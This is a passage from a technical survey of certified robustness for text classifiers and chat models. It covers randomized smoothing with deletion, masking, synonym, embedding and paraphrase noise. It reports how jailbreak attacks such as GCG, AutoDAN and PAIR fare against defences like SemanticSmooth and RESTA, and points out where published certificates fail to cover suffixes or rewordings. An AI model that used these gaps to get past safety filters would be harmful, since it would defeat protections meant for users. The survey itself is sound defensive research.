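Inserting a word changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate, which makes the proof harder. Matching copies of the two texts are no longer equally likely, and the ratio between their probabilities depends on how many words the copy keeps. The proof sorts the copies by this number and assigns the winning answer first where it helps the changed text least, as in the Neyman–Pearson argument. The algorithm then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total. Unlike Sun and colleagues' image method, this bound allows the noise level to vary within the neighbourhood.

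A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy stays above a threshold.

The experiments compare both versions with CERT-ED, which uses a fixed deletion rate, and RanMASK, which certifies only substitutions. The base model, fine-tuned on noisy texts, is RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. Each certificate uses 4,000 noisy copies and holds with 95% confidence. The four tasks are rating Yelp reviews from one to five stars, telling positive from negative film reviews (IMDB), detecting spam emails (SpamAssassin) and detecting unreliable news (LUN). For each smoothed model, the table gives the accuracy on unaltered texts, followed by the mean certified radius in words, with misclassified texts counted as radius zero.

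| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK, 90% | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

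Huang and colleagues report that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. The figure is correct, but it makes the improvement sound larger than it is. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and a few hundred positions to change, each word added to the radius multiplies the number of texts by around a million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude extends the radius by about five words.

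Much of that gain also comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can do too. The earlier CERT-ED experiments include a fixed rate of 95%, which gave a median radius of 10 words on the spam emails and an accuracy of 97.8%, slightly better than that of AdaptDel+. Against this baseline, the advantage of AdaptDel+ on the spam emails shrinks from 34 orders of magnitude to fewer than six, or about one word. It also shrinks to about one word on the news data. Adapting the rate helps most for texts much longer than average, where a single fixed rate is furthest from the best choice.

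The differences between tasks are larger than those between methods. At a fixed deletion rate of 90%, Huang and colleagues found a median radius of 6 words for both spam and unreliable news, the highest the formula allows at that rate, but only 2 for film reviews. They point out that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while the signs of fake news are spread over the whole article. The noise works when a text, like a photograph, repeats its evidence many times.

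Even redundant texts become harder to classify when the deletion rate is high enough. At 99% deletion, the median radius for spam emails rose to 25 words, but accuracy fell to 84%. On AG-News, a collection of news items averaging 38 words, accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among its four topics. At this rate, the noise deletes every word of a 38-word item in about two thirds of the copies.

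Smoothed models can also resist attacks beyond their certified radius, though not reliably. In the AdaptDel experiments, the synonym-swapping attack TextFooler reduced a smoothed model's accuracy on 200 film reviews from 86% to 48.5%. A model trained on adversarial examples without smoothing dropped from 94% to 10%. The smoothed model's drop is consistent with the proofs, because TextFooler can change far more than the two or three words that a typical certificate for a film review covers.

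AdaptDel took 2 to 4 seconds to certify one text on one graphics processor, while RanMASK took 9 to 15 seconds. AdaptDel is faster because deletion leaves much shorter texts to process. These times are for RoBERTa, and a modern language model would be far slower.

### Filling in the blanks

Both kinds of noise leave the base model with fragments of text. Zhang and colleagues proposed self-denoised smoothing in 2023, and Ji and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The method uses a language model to fill in the missing words before the text is classified, much as Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to denoise images before classifying them. It is called "self-denoised" because the same language model can both fill in the words and classify the text.

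The edit-count certificate still holds after refilling, because refilling and classification together count as one base model, as denoising and classification did for images. The only condition is that the refilling model must not see the original prompt. If it did, identical noisy copies of two different prompts could lead to different answers, and the proof would fail.

If the guesses help the classifier, p_A rises and so does the radius, but the maximum radius stays the same. At 90% masking, even a perfect reconstruction of the right answer cannot certify more than six changed words. Certifying more requires masking more words and relying on the language model to work from even less text. Refilling also cannot recover information that the noise has removed. If the visible words are "how" and "a", a fluent model can produce many plausible questions, but those words don't show whether the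 original was about a bomb or a cake. The distance remains a count of changed words, and two prompts that differ only in a masked word still produce the same refilled texts equally often.

One can train the base model to work with fragments directly instead of adding a step that fills the blanks. RanMASK and the deletion methods do this on their classification data.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

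Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use masking to defend against jailbreaks and call their method Certified Semantic Smoothing. It first splits a prompt into a fixed structure and a changeable payload. The structure consists of the developer's standing instructions and the markers that separate speakers' turns. The payload is what the user writes. The noise hides all but k randomly chosen payload tokens and leaves the structure unchanged.

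The split makes sense when the attacker cannot change the structure. The certificate then has fewer changes to cover, and the base model always receives its instructions. The method hides tokens by blocking attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when processing later ones. The visible tokens keep their original positions, and the model is never given an unfamiliar blank symbol. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, to recognise harmful requests from these partial prompts.

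With 70% of the payload visible, the reported success rate of GCG, an automated search for token strings that make a model comply, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that of AutoDAN, another automated attack, fell from 72.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% without a defence to 94.1%. The average certified radius was 14.6 tokens. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters random characters, reduced GCG's success rate to 3.5%, but its accuracy on harmless tasks was only 74.3%.

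The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. The paper says it measures accuracy on harmless tasks with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but a second set of results gives an MMLU accuracy of 67.9% at the same setting.

The certified radii cannot be right. When 70% of the payload tokens are visible, a single changed token appears in 70% of the noisy copies, so one change could turn 70% of the votes. As the masking bound shows, no certificate is possible unless the noise hides more than half of the tokens. Let ρ be the share of copies that show no changed token, and p_B the runner-up's probability. The paper's proof correctly arrives at the condition

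p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ,

but the theorem and the algorithm use

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ.

The second condition is too weak. If half of the copies show a changed token, ρ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero, so even a lead of 51% to 49% would be certified, although the attacker could change half of the votes. Under the correct condition, the method certifies no changes with 70% of the tokens visible and at most one changed token with 30% visible. With 10% visible, it certifies at most six, while the paper reports a median of 28. MMLU accuracy at 10% was 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

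The error in the theorem does not fully explain the published radii either. Even under the weaker condition, 100,000 noisy copies that all agree would certify at most seven changed tokens at the 70% setting, but the paper reports a median of eight there and the average of 14.6.

The drop in attack success does not depend on the proof and may be real, but without the proof it is only an empirical defence against known attacks. SmoothLLM's similar result against GCG suggests that much of the drop comes from damaging the attack string, which many kinds of random noise can do.

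Even with the theorem corrected, the guarantee would be narrower than the method's name suggests. "Semantic" describes the payload, but the distance only counts the payload tokens that differ, whatever they mean. The paper describes an attacker who can also insert and delete tokens, but its distance compares the two prompts position by position, so the proof covers only substitutions. GCG usually appends a suffix to the request, which makes the prompt longer and puts it outside the neighbourhood.

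Like other smoothing certificates, this one relies on an estimate of p_A from random samples, although Cheng and colleagues also call it deterministic. They use 100,000 samples, and the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Removing the uncertainty would require testing every possible selection of visible tokens, which is feasible only when the payload is very short or the noise keeps very few tokens.

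### How many edits a certificate can cover

Certificates based on edit counts are useful when their bounds are correct. They apply to any base model without access to its internals, and anyone can check whether a text lies in the neighbourhood by counting edits. They suit cases where an attacker can change only a few words, such as a spammer who has to keep most of an advertisement intact.

These certificates can't cover paraphrases because the noise would have to remove too much text. If we want to certify changes to a share c of the words in a long text, the noise must delete or hide all the changed words in at least half of the copies, even if the base model is perfect. The average number of words left visible can therefore be at most about 0.7/c, whatever the length of the text. Covering changes to a quarter of the words leaves fewer than three words visible on average. Covering changes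 to half of them, as a thorough rewording would require, leaves about 1.4.

The paraphrase of "how to make a bomb" discussed earlier was eight edits away from the original. To certify eight edits, the deletion rate must be at least 91.7%. At that rate, the noise removes all five words of the original request in 65% of the copies, so the majority answer is the base model's output for an empty text, which is the same for "how to make a cake". Huang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, calling edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

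## Noise on synonyms and word embeddings

An edit count treats all word replacements alike, so changing "film" to "movie" counts as much towards the radius as changing "bomb" to "cake". Two groups of methods try to take some account of meaning when defining the neighbourhood. The first allows only replacements from a table of synonyms. The second measures the distance between the embeddings of the old word and the new one. Because embeddings are vectors, the second group can use Gaussian noise, which Cheng and colleagues call "ill-defined for token inputs".

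### A fixed table of synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the attacker replace every word of a text at once, but only with synonyms from a table. To build the table, it first adjusts GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It then counts two words as synonyms if their adjusted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

The noise replaces each word with a member of a larger set, chosen at random with equal probability. To build this set, SAFER follows chains of synonyms (a synonym of a synonym, and so on) and keeps the 100 most similar words it reaches, or all of them if there are fewer.

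Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "great" and the noise sets of these two words share 90 of their 100 members. Whenever the noise draws a shared member, the copy could have come from either text, so this swap can lower p_A by at most 0.1. If the attacker changes several words, the copies match only when every draw is a shared member. The total shift is therefore at most

1 − q₁·q₂·…·qₙ,

where qᵢ is the smallest overlap between the noise set of word i and that of any of its synonyms. With two possible answers, the certificate holds as long as p_A minus the shift is above one half, as with masking noise. Ye and colleagues prove that no method can improve this bound from the class probabilities alone.

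The product shrinks quickly in a long text. If the attacker can change 69 words and each pair of noise sets shares 99 of 100 members, the shift exceeds one half and no certificate is possible. Yet SAFER certified most film reviews, which are typically about 200 words long, against changes to every word. So in each certified review, all but at most 68 words must have either no synonym in the table or the same noise set as all their synonyms. Swapping words with identical noise sets does not change the smoothed model's output, even if the words are at opposite ends of a chain of synonyms and differ in meaning.

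This trade-off depends on the size of the noise sets. With at most 20 words per set, a small network classified 88.5% of the film reviews correctly and certified 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000 words, they were 67.5% and 65.1%, so nearly every correct answer was certified, but far fewer answers were correct.

SAFER's results were strong for 2020. Earlier certified defences tracked the range of possible values through each layer of a network and could not handle BERT, then a leading language model. SAFER certified 87.4% of film reviews with BERT as the base model. TextFooler, an attack that later studies used as a standard, reduced BERT's accuracy without smoothing from 91% to 20.1%. SAFER certified only 24.9% of Amazon product reviews, though the best earlier method had certified 14%.

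The certificate gives no protection against synonyms outside the table. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, attacked a SAFER model with three programs that choose their own replacements. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.8% to 23.8% under TextFooler, 30.9% under PWWS and 38.2% under BAE, which uses BERT to find words that fit the gap. The proof remains correct because these attacks used replacements outside the table. TextFooler usually requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between swapped words, a much looser limit than SAFER's 0.8.

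A larger table would cover more attacks but also contain more replacements that change the meaning. Each word has the same list in every sentence, so if "penalty" is on the list for "fine", the neighbourhood of "a fine performance" includes "a penalty performance". Chiang and Lee found that most of the WordNet replacements that PWWS makes are synonyms of the wrong sense of the word. The table also cannot represent a rephrasing, because each new word has to replace the word at the same position in the original text. *CluCERT* (2025), a later certification method for large language models, still builds its noise by masking some words and putting similar words in their place.

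### Four kinds of noise in Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies classifiers against synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion, using different noise for each.

For synonym swaps, the noise draws close synonyms more often than distant ones. The method ranks the synonyms of each word by cosine similarity, and the probability of a draw falls exponentially with rank, at a rate ε. The radius counts the total number of rank steps over all words. If p_A is the probability of the winning answer and the runner-up gets the rest, the radius for a clear winner is

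−(1/ε)·log(2·(1 − p_A)).

With lists of 250 synonyms, ε is 0.02, and a p_A of 0.99 gives a radius of about 196 steps. An attacker could replace each word of a 49-word text with its fourth-closest synonym and stay within that radius.

The formula requires the noise around "excellent" to be a shifted copy of the noise around "good". But when the smoothed model receives "excellent", it draws from the synonyms of "excellent", and some of these may be missing from the list for "good". The likelihood ratio is then infinite for some copies, and the formula no longer limits how far p_A can fall. The formula would be valid if all synonyms lay along a line in a common order, but they generally don't. SAFER avoids the problem by comparing the synonym sets directly.

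For reordering, the noise shuffles words within groups, and the radius is the sum of the distances the words move. For insertions, the noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. For deletions, it shuffles the whole text and blanks words at random. Under a full shuffle, every reordering of a text produces the same noisy copies, so the smoothed model must give "Ann owes Bob" and "Bob owes Ann" the same answer. Shuffling usually preserves topic and sentiment, but not the meaning of most instructions to a language model.

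The table gives certified accuracy for BERT at the lowest noise level, measured on 500 texts per dataset, with 100,000 noisy copies of each text. Without a defence, BERT classified 93.7% of the news items, 94.4% of the product reviews and 91.5% of the film reviews correctly.

| Change | What the radius measures | News (AG-News) | Products (Amazon) | Films (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swaps | Rank steps | 92.8% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
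| Reordering | Positions moved | 95.6% | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| Insertion | Distance between embeddings, plus positions moved | 93.6% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Deletion | Words deleted, plus positions moved | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

These percentages count a text as certified whatever its radius. As the required radius grows, certified accuracy declines and then drops abruptly to zero. Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS beat the earlier methods SAFER and CISS in all settings, but at the highest noise level CISS certified 84.0% of film reviews against synonym swaps and Text-CRS certified 78.8%.

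They also tested the smoothed models on texts that had fooled an undefended classifier. On film reviews altered by TextFooler, SAFER had a certified accuracy of 83.8% with BERT. Moon and colleagues measured only 23.8%, probably because they ran the attack against the defended model, which is a much harder test.

### How many words lie within an embedding radius

For insertions, Text-CRS treats the embeddings of a whole text as one long list of numbers, like the pixels of an image, so the Gaussian certificate applies without change. If σ is 1 and p_A is 0.977, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every list within a Euclidean distance of 2 of the original.

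Almost none of these lists correspond to a text, because the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points. The practical value of the radius depends on how many of these points lie within it.

Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. In BERT's embedding space, a radius of 2 included about 53% of the five nearest neighbours and 11% of the fifty nearest, or between five and six of those fifty on average. In the GloVe space they used for a smaller network, a radius of 0.2 included about 7% of the three nearest neighbours, so roughly four out of five words had no neighbour within the radius.

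An edit-count certificate with a radius of one covers every replacement of a single word. For a text of 200 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about ten million texts. An embedding radius of 2 would cover around 1,100 texts with one changed word, counting only each word's fifty nearest neighbours. It can also cover texts with several small changes. The squared distances add up, so a radius of 2 allows four replacements at distance 1 each.

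The paper presents the nearest-neighbour figures as the share of inserted words that the models can withstand, but the figures fit replacements better. Text-CRS keeps the length of a text fixed, so an inserted word takes the place of a padding symbol or the last word. There is no reason to expect the inserted word to be close to either.

Token embeddings give a usable certificate in that anyone with the model's embedding table can check whether a text lies within the radius by adding up the squared distances between the old tokens and the new ones. But the words the certificate covers may not be synonyms. Word embeddings tend to place weekdays, digits and opposites close together, so changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" may change the embedding only slightly.

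### Rescaling the embeddings

An embedding radius has no meaning on its own. Suppose we multiply every vector in the embedding table by ten and insert a layer that divides by ten before the rest of the model. The new model gives the same answer to every text. If we also multiply the noise by ten, the certified radius grows tenfold, but the certificate covers the same texts.

Radii from different models are not comparable. Text-CRS uses a σ between 0.1 and 0.3 for the GloVe network and between 0.5 and 1.5 for BERT, because the two sets of embeddings differ in dimension and magnitude. The useful quantity is the radius divided by the distance to other tokens.

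Rescaling the embedding space equally in all directions leaves the order of a word's neighbours unchanged. If we instead stretch it more in some directions than in others, and add a layer that undoes the stretch, the model still gives the same answers but different words become neighbours. Which prompts are close to each other therefore depends on how the embeddings are designed and cannot be determined from the model's behaviour on text.

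In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) train the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push other words apart, so that a given radius includes more synonyms and fewer other words. In the extreme case, synonyms would have identical vectors and the smoothed model could not tell them apart. The neighbourhood would then again depend on a fixed list of synonyms that somebody chose in advance.

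### The noise needed to cover several words

Their method, Text-RS, treats synonym swaps as shifts of the embeddings and calculates how much noise a certificate needs. If an attacker replaces m words and each replacement moves an embedding by a distance Δ, the total shift has length Δ√m. The Gaussian certificate covers it if

σ ≥ Δ√m / Φ⁻¹(p_A).

At p_A = 0.99, one replacement needs a σ of 0.43Δ and ten replacements need 1.36Δ.

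The same σ limits how well the base model can read the text. If we see one noisy embedding and know that it came from one of two equally likely words at distance Δ, the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(Δ/(2σ)). This probability is 88% with just enough noise to certify one replacement, 64% with enough for ten, and 55% with enough for a hundred, which is close to chance.

The noise needed to cover many replacements makes individual words nearly unreadable, as does hiding most of the tokens. The bound applies to replacements at distance Δ, so synonyms with very similar embeddings need less noise than words whose embeddings are far apart.

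Text-RS also adapts the noise to each word, using a larger σ where the synonyms are further away. This weakens its proof, because the theorem keeps σ fixed when one word replaces another, but the smoothed model may use a different σ for the new word. The reported results are accuracies under known attacks. With BERT, Text-RS correctly classified 91.2% of unaltered film reviews and between 37.8% and 40.5% under three attacks that use language models to choose replacements.

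Moon and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the hidden layers as well as the input and state a theorem in which every extra noisy layer enlarges the radius. If σ is 1 throughout, each extra layer doubles it. The theorem cannot be true for all networks. A network can multiply its internal values by a huge number before the second noisy layer, so the noise there has practically no effect. It then behaves like a network with noise on the input only, whose radius cannot be increased.

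### Counting tokens and distances together

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings. Its certificate accounts for both the number of changed tokens and the distance their embeddings move. The stated aim is a finer guarantee than one based only on a token count, which treats every token change as equally severe.

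As a simplified example of such a combination, suppose the noise hides 30% of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the rest. With hiding alone, one changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, so no certificate is possible. With the Gaussian noise, the noisy copies of the two prompts overlap somewhat even when the change is visible. If the new token is at distance σ from the old one, the total variation distance between their noisy embeddings is 0.38. The change can then lower p_A by at most 0.7 × 0.38, or about 0.27, so a p_A above 0.77 is enough for a certificate. If the new token is at distance 4σ, the change can lower p_A by up to about 0.67, nearly as much as without the Gaussian noise, and no certificate is possible.

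The ICML method also handles suffixes by padding the prompt with a fixed number of dummy tokens and treating an attacker's suffix as a replacement for them, so both prompts have the same length. The paper claims a certificate for arbitrary suffixes within this fixed length. Such a guarantee is possible in principle, even though the attacker can choose any tokens, because the vocabulary is finite. If D is the largest embedding distance between the dummy token and any other token, a suffix of m tokens moves the embeddings by at most D√m. But covering 20 tokens with Gaussian noise alone at p_A = 0.99 would require a σ of 1.9D, enough to obscure the request itself. Selecting only some of the tokens reduces the noise required, since many copies then contain few or no suffix tokens.

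This neighbourhood suits suffix attacks such as GCG, but it doesn't cover rewordings of the request. It also includes suffixes that should change the answer.

Similar combinations exist for other data. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adds noise only to a random subset of the pixels in an image or the nodes in a graph. This suits cases where an attacker can change only some of them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters that receive both text and an image. Its proof uses the Neyman–Pearson argument to handle discrete noise on the tokens and continuous noise on the image jointly. The continuous part of that input is an image, so the usual distance between images applies to it, but a text-only prompt has no such part.

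### Embedding noise without a certificate

In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) use embedding noise to defend chatbots against jailbreaks. Their method, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the user's part of the prompt. The model predicts the next token of its answer from each copy, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to the answer. After 20 tokens, the model continues the answer using the original prompt, which saves computation. This works because a model that begins with a refusal usually continues to refuse.

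On Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023, RESTA reduced the success rate of GCG from 94% to 9%, while a measure of answer quality fell from 61.5 to 57.7. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to a similar 7%, but answer quality fell to 27.8. With stronger noise, RESTA lowered GCG's success rate to 2%. Against PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request in natural language, the same stronger noise lowered the success rate from 84.1% to only 30.4%. One plausible reason is that noise that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves a reworded harmful request.

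Hase and colleagues call RESTA "analogous to randomized smoothing" but don't claim a certificate. Ten copies would be too few for a useful certificate. Even if all ten agree, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. Certifying a 20-token answer would also require a guarantee for each vote.

Two of the four noise types in the experiments rule out a certificate for almost any token swap, however many noisy copies one makes. The "hard" type lengthens or shortens each embedding but keeps it on the same line through the origin. Two tokens on different lines then have practically no noisy copies in common, so the total variation distance between their noise distributions is 1. Noise at right angles to the embedding has the same problem. The hard type may therefore be useless for a proof, even though it gave the best balance between safety and answer quality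 against PAIR.

### Sentence embeddings

To cover paraphrases, we could add Gaussian noise to the embedding of the whole prompt, decode each noisy embedding into text and pass the text to a language model. The decoder and the language model together would be the base model, and the certificate would cover every prompt whose embedding lies within distance R of the original's.

The proof would be valid even with an imperfect decoder, but the answers would be useful only if the decoder could recover the request from a noisy vector. A prompt may contain names, figures or several paragraphs of instructions, and losing one detail can change the correct answer. A classifier that takes the sentence vector as input needs no decoder, but it cannot write an answer.

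One run of the encoder can check whether a particular prompt lies within the radius, but it is much harder to show that all harmful rewordings of a request do. One approach is to bound the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If changing one token moves the sentence vector by at most L, any change of up to R/L tokens stays within a radius of R. But this turns the guarantee back into a token count, and L has to allow for the worst possible change to any token. A paraphrase with entirely new words would usually exceed that count even if its vector were close to the original's.

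CISS, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2022, maps text into a learned semantic space before adding noise. Zhang, Hong and colleagues object that its radius applies only in that space and doesn't translate into a number of word changes. The encoder's mistakes, such as those with negation, also affect which texts count as neighbours.

### The same noise in text privacy

Researchers in text privacy use noise on word embeddings for a different purpose. They want to publish or analyse texts without revealing exactly which words somebody wrote. In 2020, Feyisetan and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the embedding of each word and replacing the word with whichever real word is nearest to the result. With noise whose density falls exponentially with distance, the method satisfies a condition called metric differential privacy. For any two original words w and w′ and any output word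 v,

P(v | w) ≤ exp(ε·d(w, w′))·P(v | w′),

where d is the distance between the embeddings. The closer two words are, the less the output reveals about which of them was the original.

The same inequality yields a robustness certificate, because it limits how much the distribution of noisy copies changes when an attacker replaces a word. For a whole text, the distances of the individual replacements add up to a total d. The base model's error probability can then grow by a factor of at most exp(ε·d), so the winning answer keeps its majority as long as

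d < −(1/ε)·log(2·(1 − p_A)).

This is the same expression as for synonym swaps in Text-CRS, whose noise comes from research on differential privacy. Here the condition holds for actual embedding distances rather than for ranks in separate lists. Rounding to the nearest word doesn't weaken the guarantee, and it gives the base model ordinary words instead of vectors that match no token. The method could therefore work with a language model that accepts only text.

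But the rounding doesn't produce sensible sentences. In *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022), Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum criticise methods that perturb each word separately. The privacy guarantee weakens as the text gets longer, because every word adds to what the output may reveal. Replacing each word without regard to the others damages grammar and content. These methods also keep the number of words and the sentence structure, which can help identify the author.

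Because of the same limits, longer rewordings use up more of a certificate's radius, and the noise never produces a sentence with a different structure. Mattern and colleagues propose replacing word-level noise with a language model that paraphrases the whole text.

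## Paraphrase as noise

A language model that paraphrases a prompt can change its length, sentence structure and all of its words at once, which neither masking nor embedding noise can do. Random paraphrasing is therefore the most natural candidate for a semantic counterpart to Gaussian noise. The smoothed model would answer many paraphrases of the prompt and take a vote over the answers. If an attack depends on its exact wording, most paraphrases should break it.

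### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, built such a system, SemanticSmooth, which has seven ways of rewriting a prompt. Three change single words by correcting the spelling, putting every verb in the past tense, or replacing nouns and verbs with similar words. Three others paraphrase the prompt, summarize it or translate it into French. The last converts it to Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists. The chat model under attack does the rewriting, and because it samples its words at random, each request produces a different copy.

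A small network called the policy takes the prompt as input and assigns a probability to each of the seven transformations. Training rewards it when a rewritten jailbreak leads to a refusal and when a rewritten harmless prompt leads to a correct answer. The trained policy mostly summarizes or reformats jailbreaks. For harmless prompts, it assigns higher probability to spelling correction and tense change, which alter the text least.

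The chat model then answers every copy, and a judge model (GPT-3.5-turbo) classifies each answer as a refusal or not. The user receives one answer drawn at random from the majority side, so the vote determines only whether the system refuses, not the content of the answer.

In tests with 150 harmful requests on Vicuna-13B, SemanticSmooth reduced the success rate of GCG from 97.3% to 4.0% and that of PAIR from 93.7% to 22.0%. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the score fell only from 86.9% to 84.4%, compared with a score of 58.7% for the version of SmoothLLM that swaps characters.

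These attacks targeted the undefended model. In a 2024 preprint of the same work, Ji and colleagues also attacked the defended model directly, using 50 requests. The table gives the preprint's success rates on Vicuna-13B for both tests. The undefended rates differ between the tests, so rates should be compared only within a column.

| Noise | PAIR, aimed at the undefended model | PAIR, aimed at the defence | AutoDAN, aimed at the undefended model | AutoDAN, aimed at the defence | AlpacaEval |
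|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% | 86.9% |
| Spelling correction | 52% | 68% | 50% | 84% | 81.9% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 64% | 52% | 66% | 76.0% |
| Summary | 28% | 38% | 28% | 46% | 63.1% |
| Learned policy | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% | 84.4% |

Plain paraphrasing helps much less once the attacker adapts to it. Summarizing works better, probably because it discards part of the prompt, but it lowers answer quality the most.

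SemanticSmooth has no certificate. Ji and colleagues use the voting method of Cohen and colleagues but don't define a neighbourhood of prompts in which the result must hold. A proof would have to bound how much the distribution of rewrites can change when an attacker changes the prompt.

### Paraphrase noise against the Gaussian checklist

Paraphrasing with a language model provides two things that a proof needs. One call to the model samples a noisy copy z of the prompt x. If the model is open, anyone can also calculate p(z|x), the probability of that rewrite, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens. The properties that made the Gaussian proof work are harder to reproduce.

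1. Gaussian noise has the same shape around every input, but paraphrase noise does not. "What time is it?" has a handful of natural rewrites and a long request has billions, and which ones the model favours depends on the original wording. SemanticSmooth adds to this variation by choosing the transformation according to the prompt. An attacker who makes a jailbreak look harmless to the policy also gets gentler noise. The noise can therefore change within a neighbourhood, which the image method of Sun and colleagues does not allow.

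2. For Gaussian noise, the distance between two inputs determines how the likelihood ratio varies. For paraphrase noise, the ratio is a product of one ratio per token, and no known distance between prompts limits it. We can calculate it for two given prompts, but the result tells us nothing about a third.

3. Gaussian noise can reach every point from every input. In a formal sense paraphrase noise can too, since a language model gives every token some probability, however small. But a certificate needs the two sets of copies to share a large part of their probability. A rewrite with a chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ contributes nothing.

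4. One parameter sets the strength of Gaussian noise, and the radius grows in proportion. Sampling from a language model also has such a parameter, the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely as it rises. But there is no radius for it to scale. Raising the temperature eventually produces nonsense instead of more distant paraphrases.

5. Models can stay accurate under Gaussian noise, at least on images. Here paraphrase noise does well, as the AlpacaEval score of the learned policy shows. It isn't harmless, though. With paraphrasing alone, Vicuna's accuracy on PiQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 68.4% to 49.6%. The change of tense turned the instruction "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review".

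The missing link between distance and likelihood ratio is the most serious gap. A certificate needs a bound because it must cover every prompt in the neighbourhood, including those nobody has listed. For a known prompt x′, or a list of a thousand wordings, one can run the smoothed model directly.

### An example with three rewrites

Suppose a rewriter can turn prompt x into only three texts, and can turn an attacker's prompt x′ into the same three texts with slightly different probabilities.

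| Rewrite | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio (x′ over x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

Let p_A be 0.95. As in the Gaussian proof, the worst base model returns A on the rewrites with the lowest ratios until their probability under x adds up to 0.95. (For a finite list, this is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a required amount at the lowest cost.) It returns A on the first two rewrites, which make up 0.9, and half the time on the third. Under x′, this gives

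0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90.

The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.1, so the cruder bound is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Both bounds are far above one half, so the smoothed model must answer A to x′.

Now take a third prompt x″ that has the same meaning as x but is a statement instead of a question. The rewriter keeps the form of its input, so the three rewrites of x″ all differ from those of x. The worst base model can return A on every rewrite of x and on no rewrite of x″, so the bound is 0. The smoothed model may well answer x″ correctly, but we can't prove it from what we observed about x.

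Long prompts tend towards this second case, because small differences add up over a rewrite. Suppose the rewriter makes a series of independent choices between two equally suitable words, with probabilities of 50/50 for x and 60/40 for x′. The total variation distance is 0.1 after one choice, about 0.34 after 20, and about 0.85 after 200. After 200 choices, even the full likelihood-ratio bound falls from a p_A of 0.99 to roughly 0.3. Yet the two prompts could mean exactly the same thing, and no reader would notice the difference in word choice from a single rewrite.

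### Rewriting to one canonical text

The overlap would be complete if the rewriter turned all prompts with the same meaning into one canonical text. Every paraphrase of x would then reach the base model as the same text and get the same answer, so the system would be robust to paraphrasing without a vote or an estimate of p_A.

One simple rewriter of this kind converts all letters to lower case, which guarantees that capitalisation never affects the answer. This guarantee is easy to prove because anyone can read the program, but it covers only the changes that the program removes.

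To recognise meaning, the rewriter would have to be something like a language model. The difficulty then becomes proving that it returns the canonical text for every paraphrase, including those an attacker writes to confuse it. This is again a claim about the robustness of a neural network, but one that outputs a whole text instead of one of a few labels. The rewriter must also give prompts with different meanings different outputs, since one that turned every prompt into "hello" would be perfectly robust but useless. As with a distance fitted to the task, a rewriter good enough for a safety filter would already have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the filter's job.

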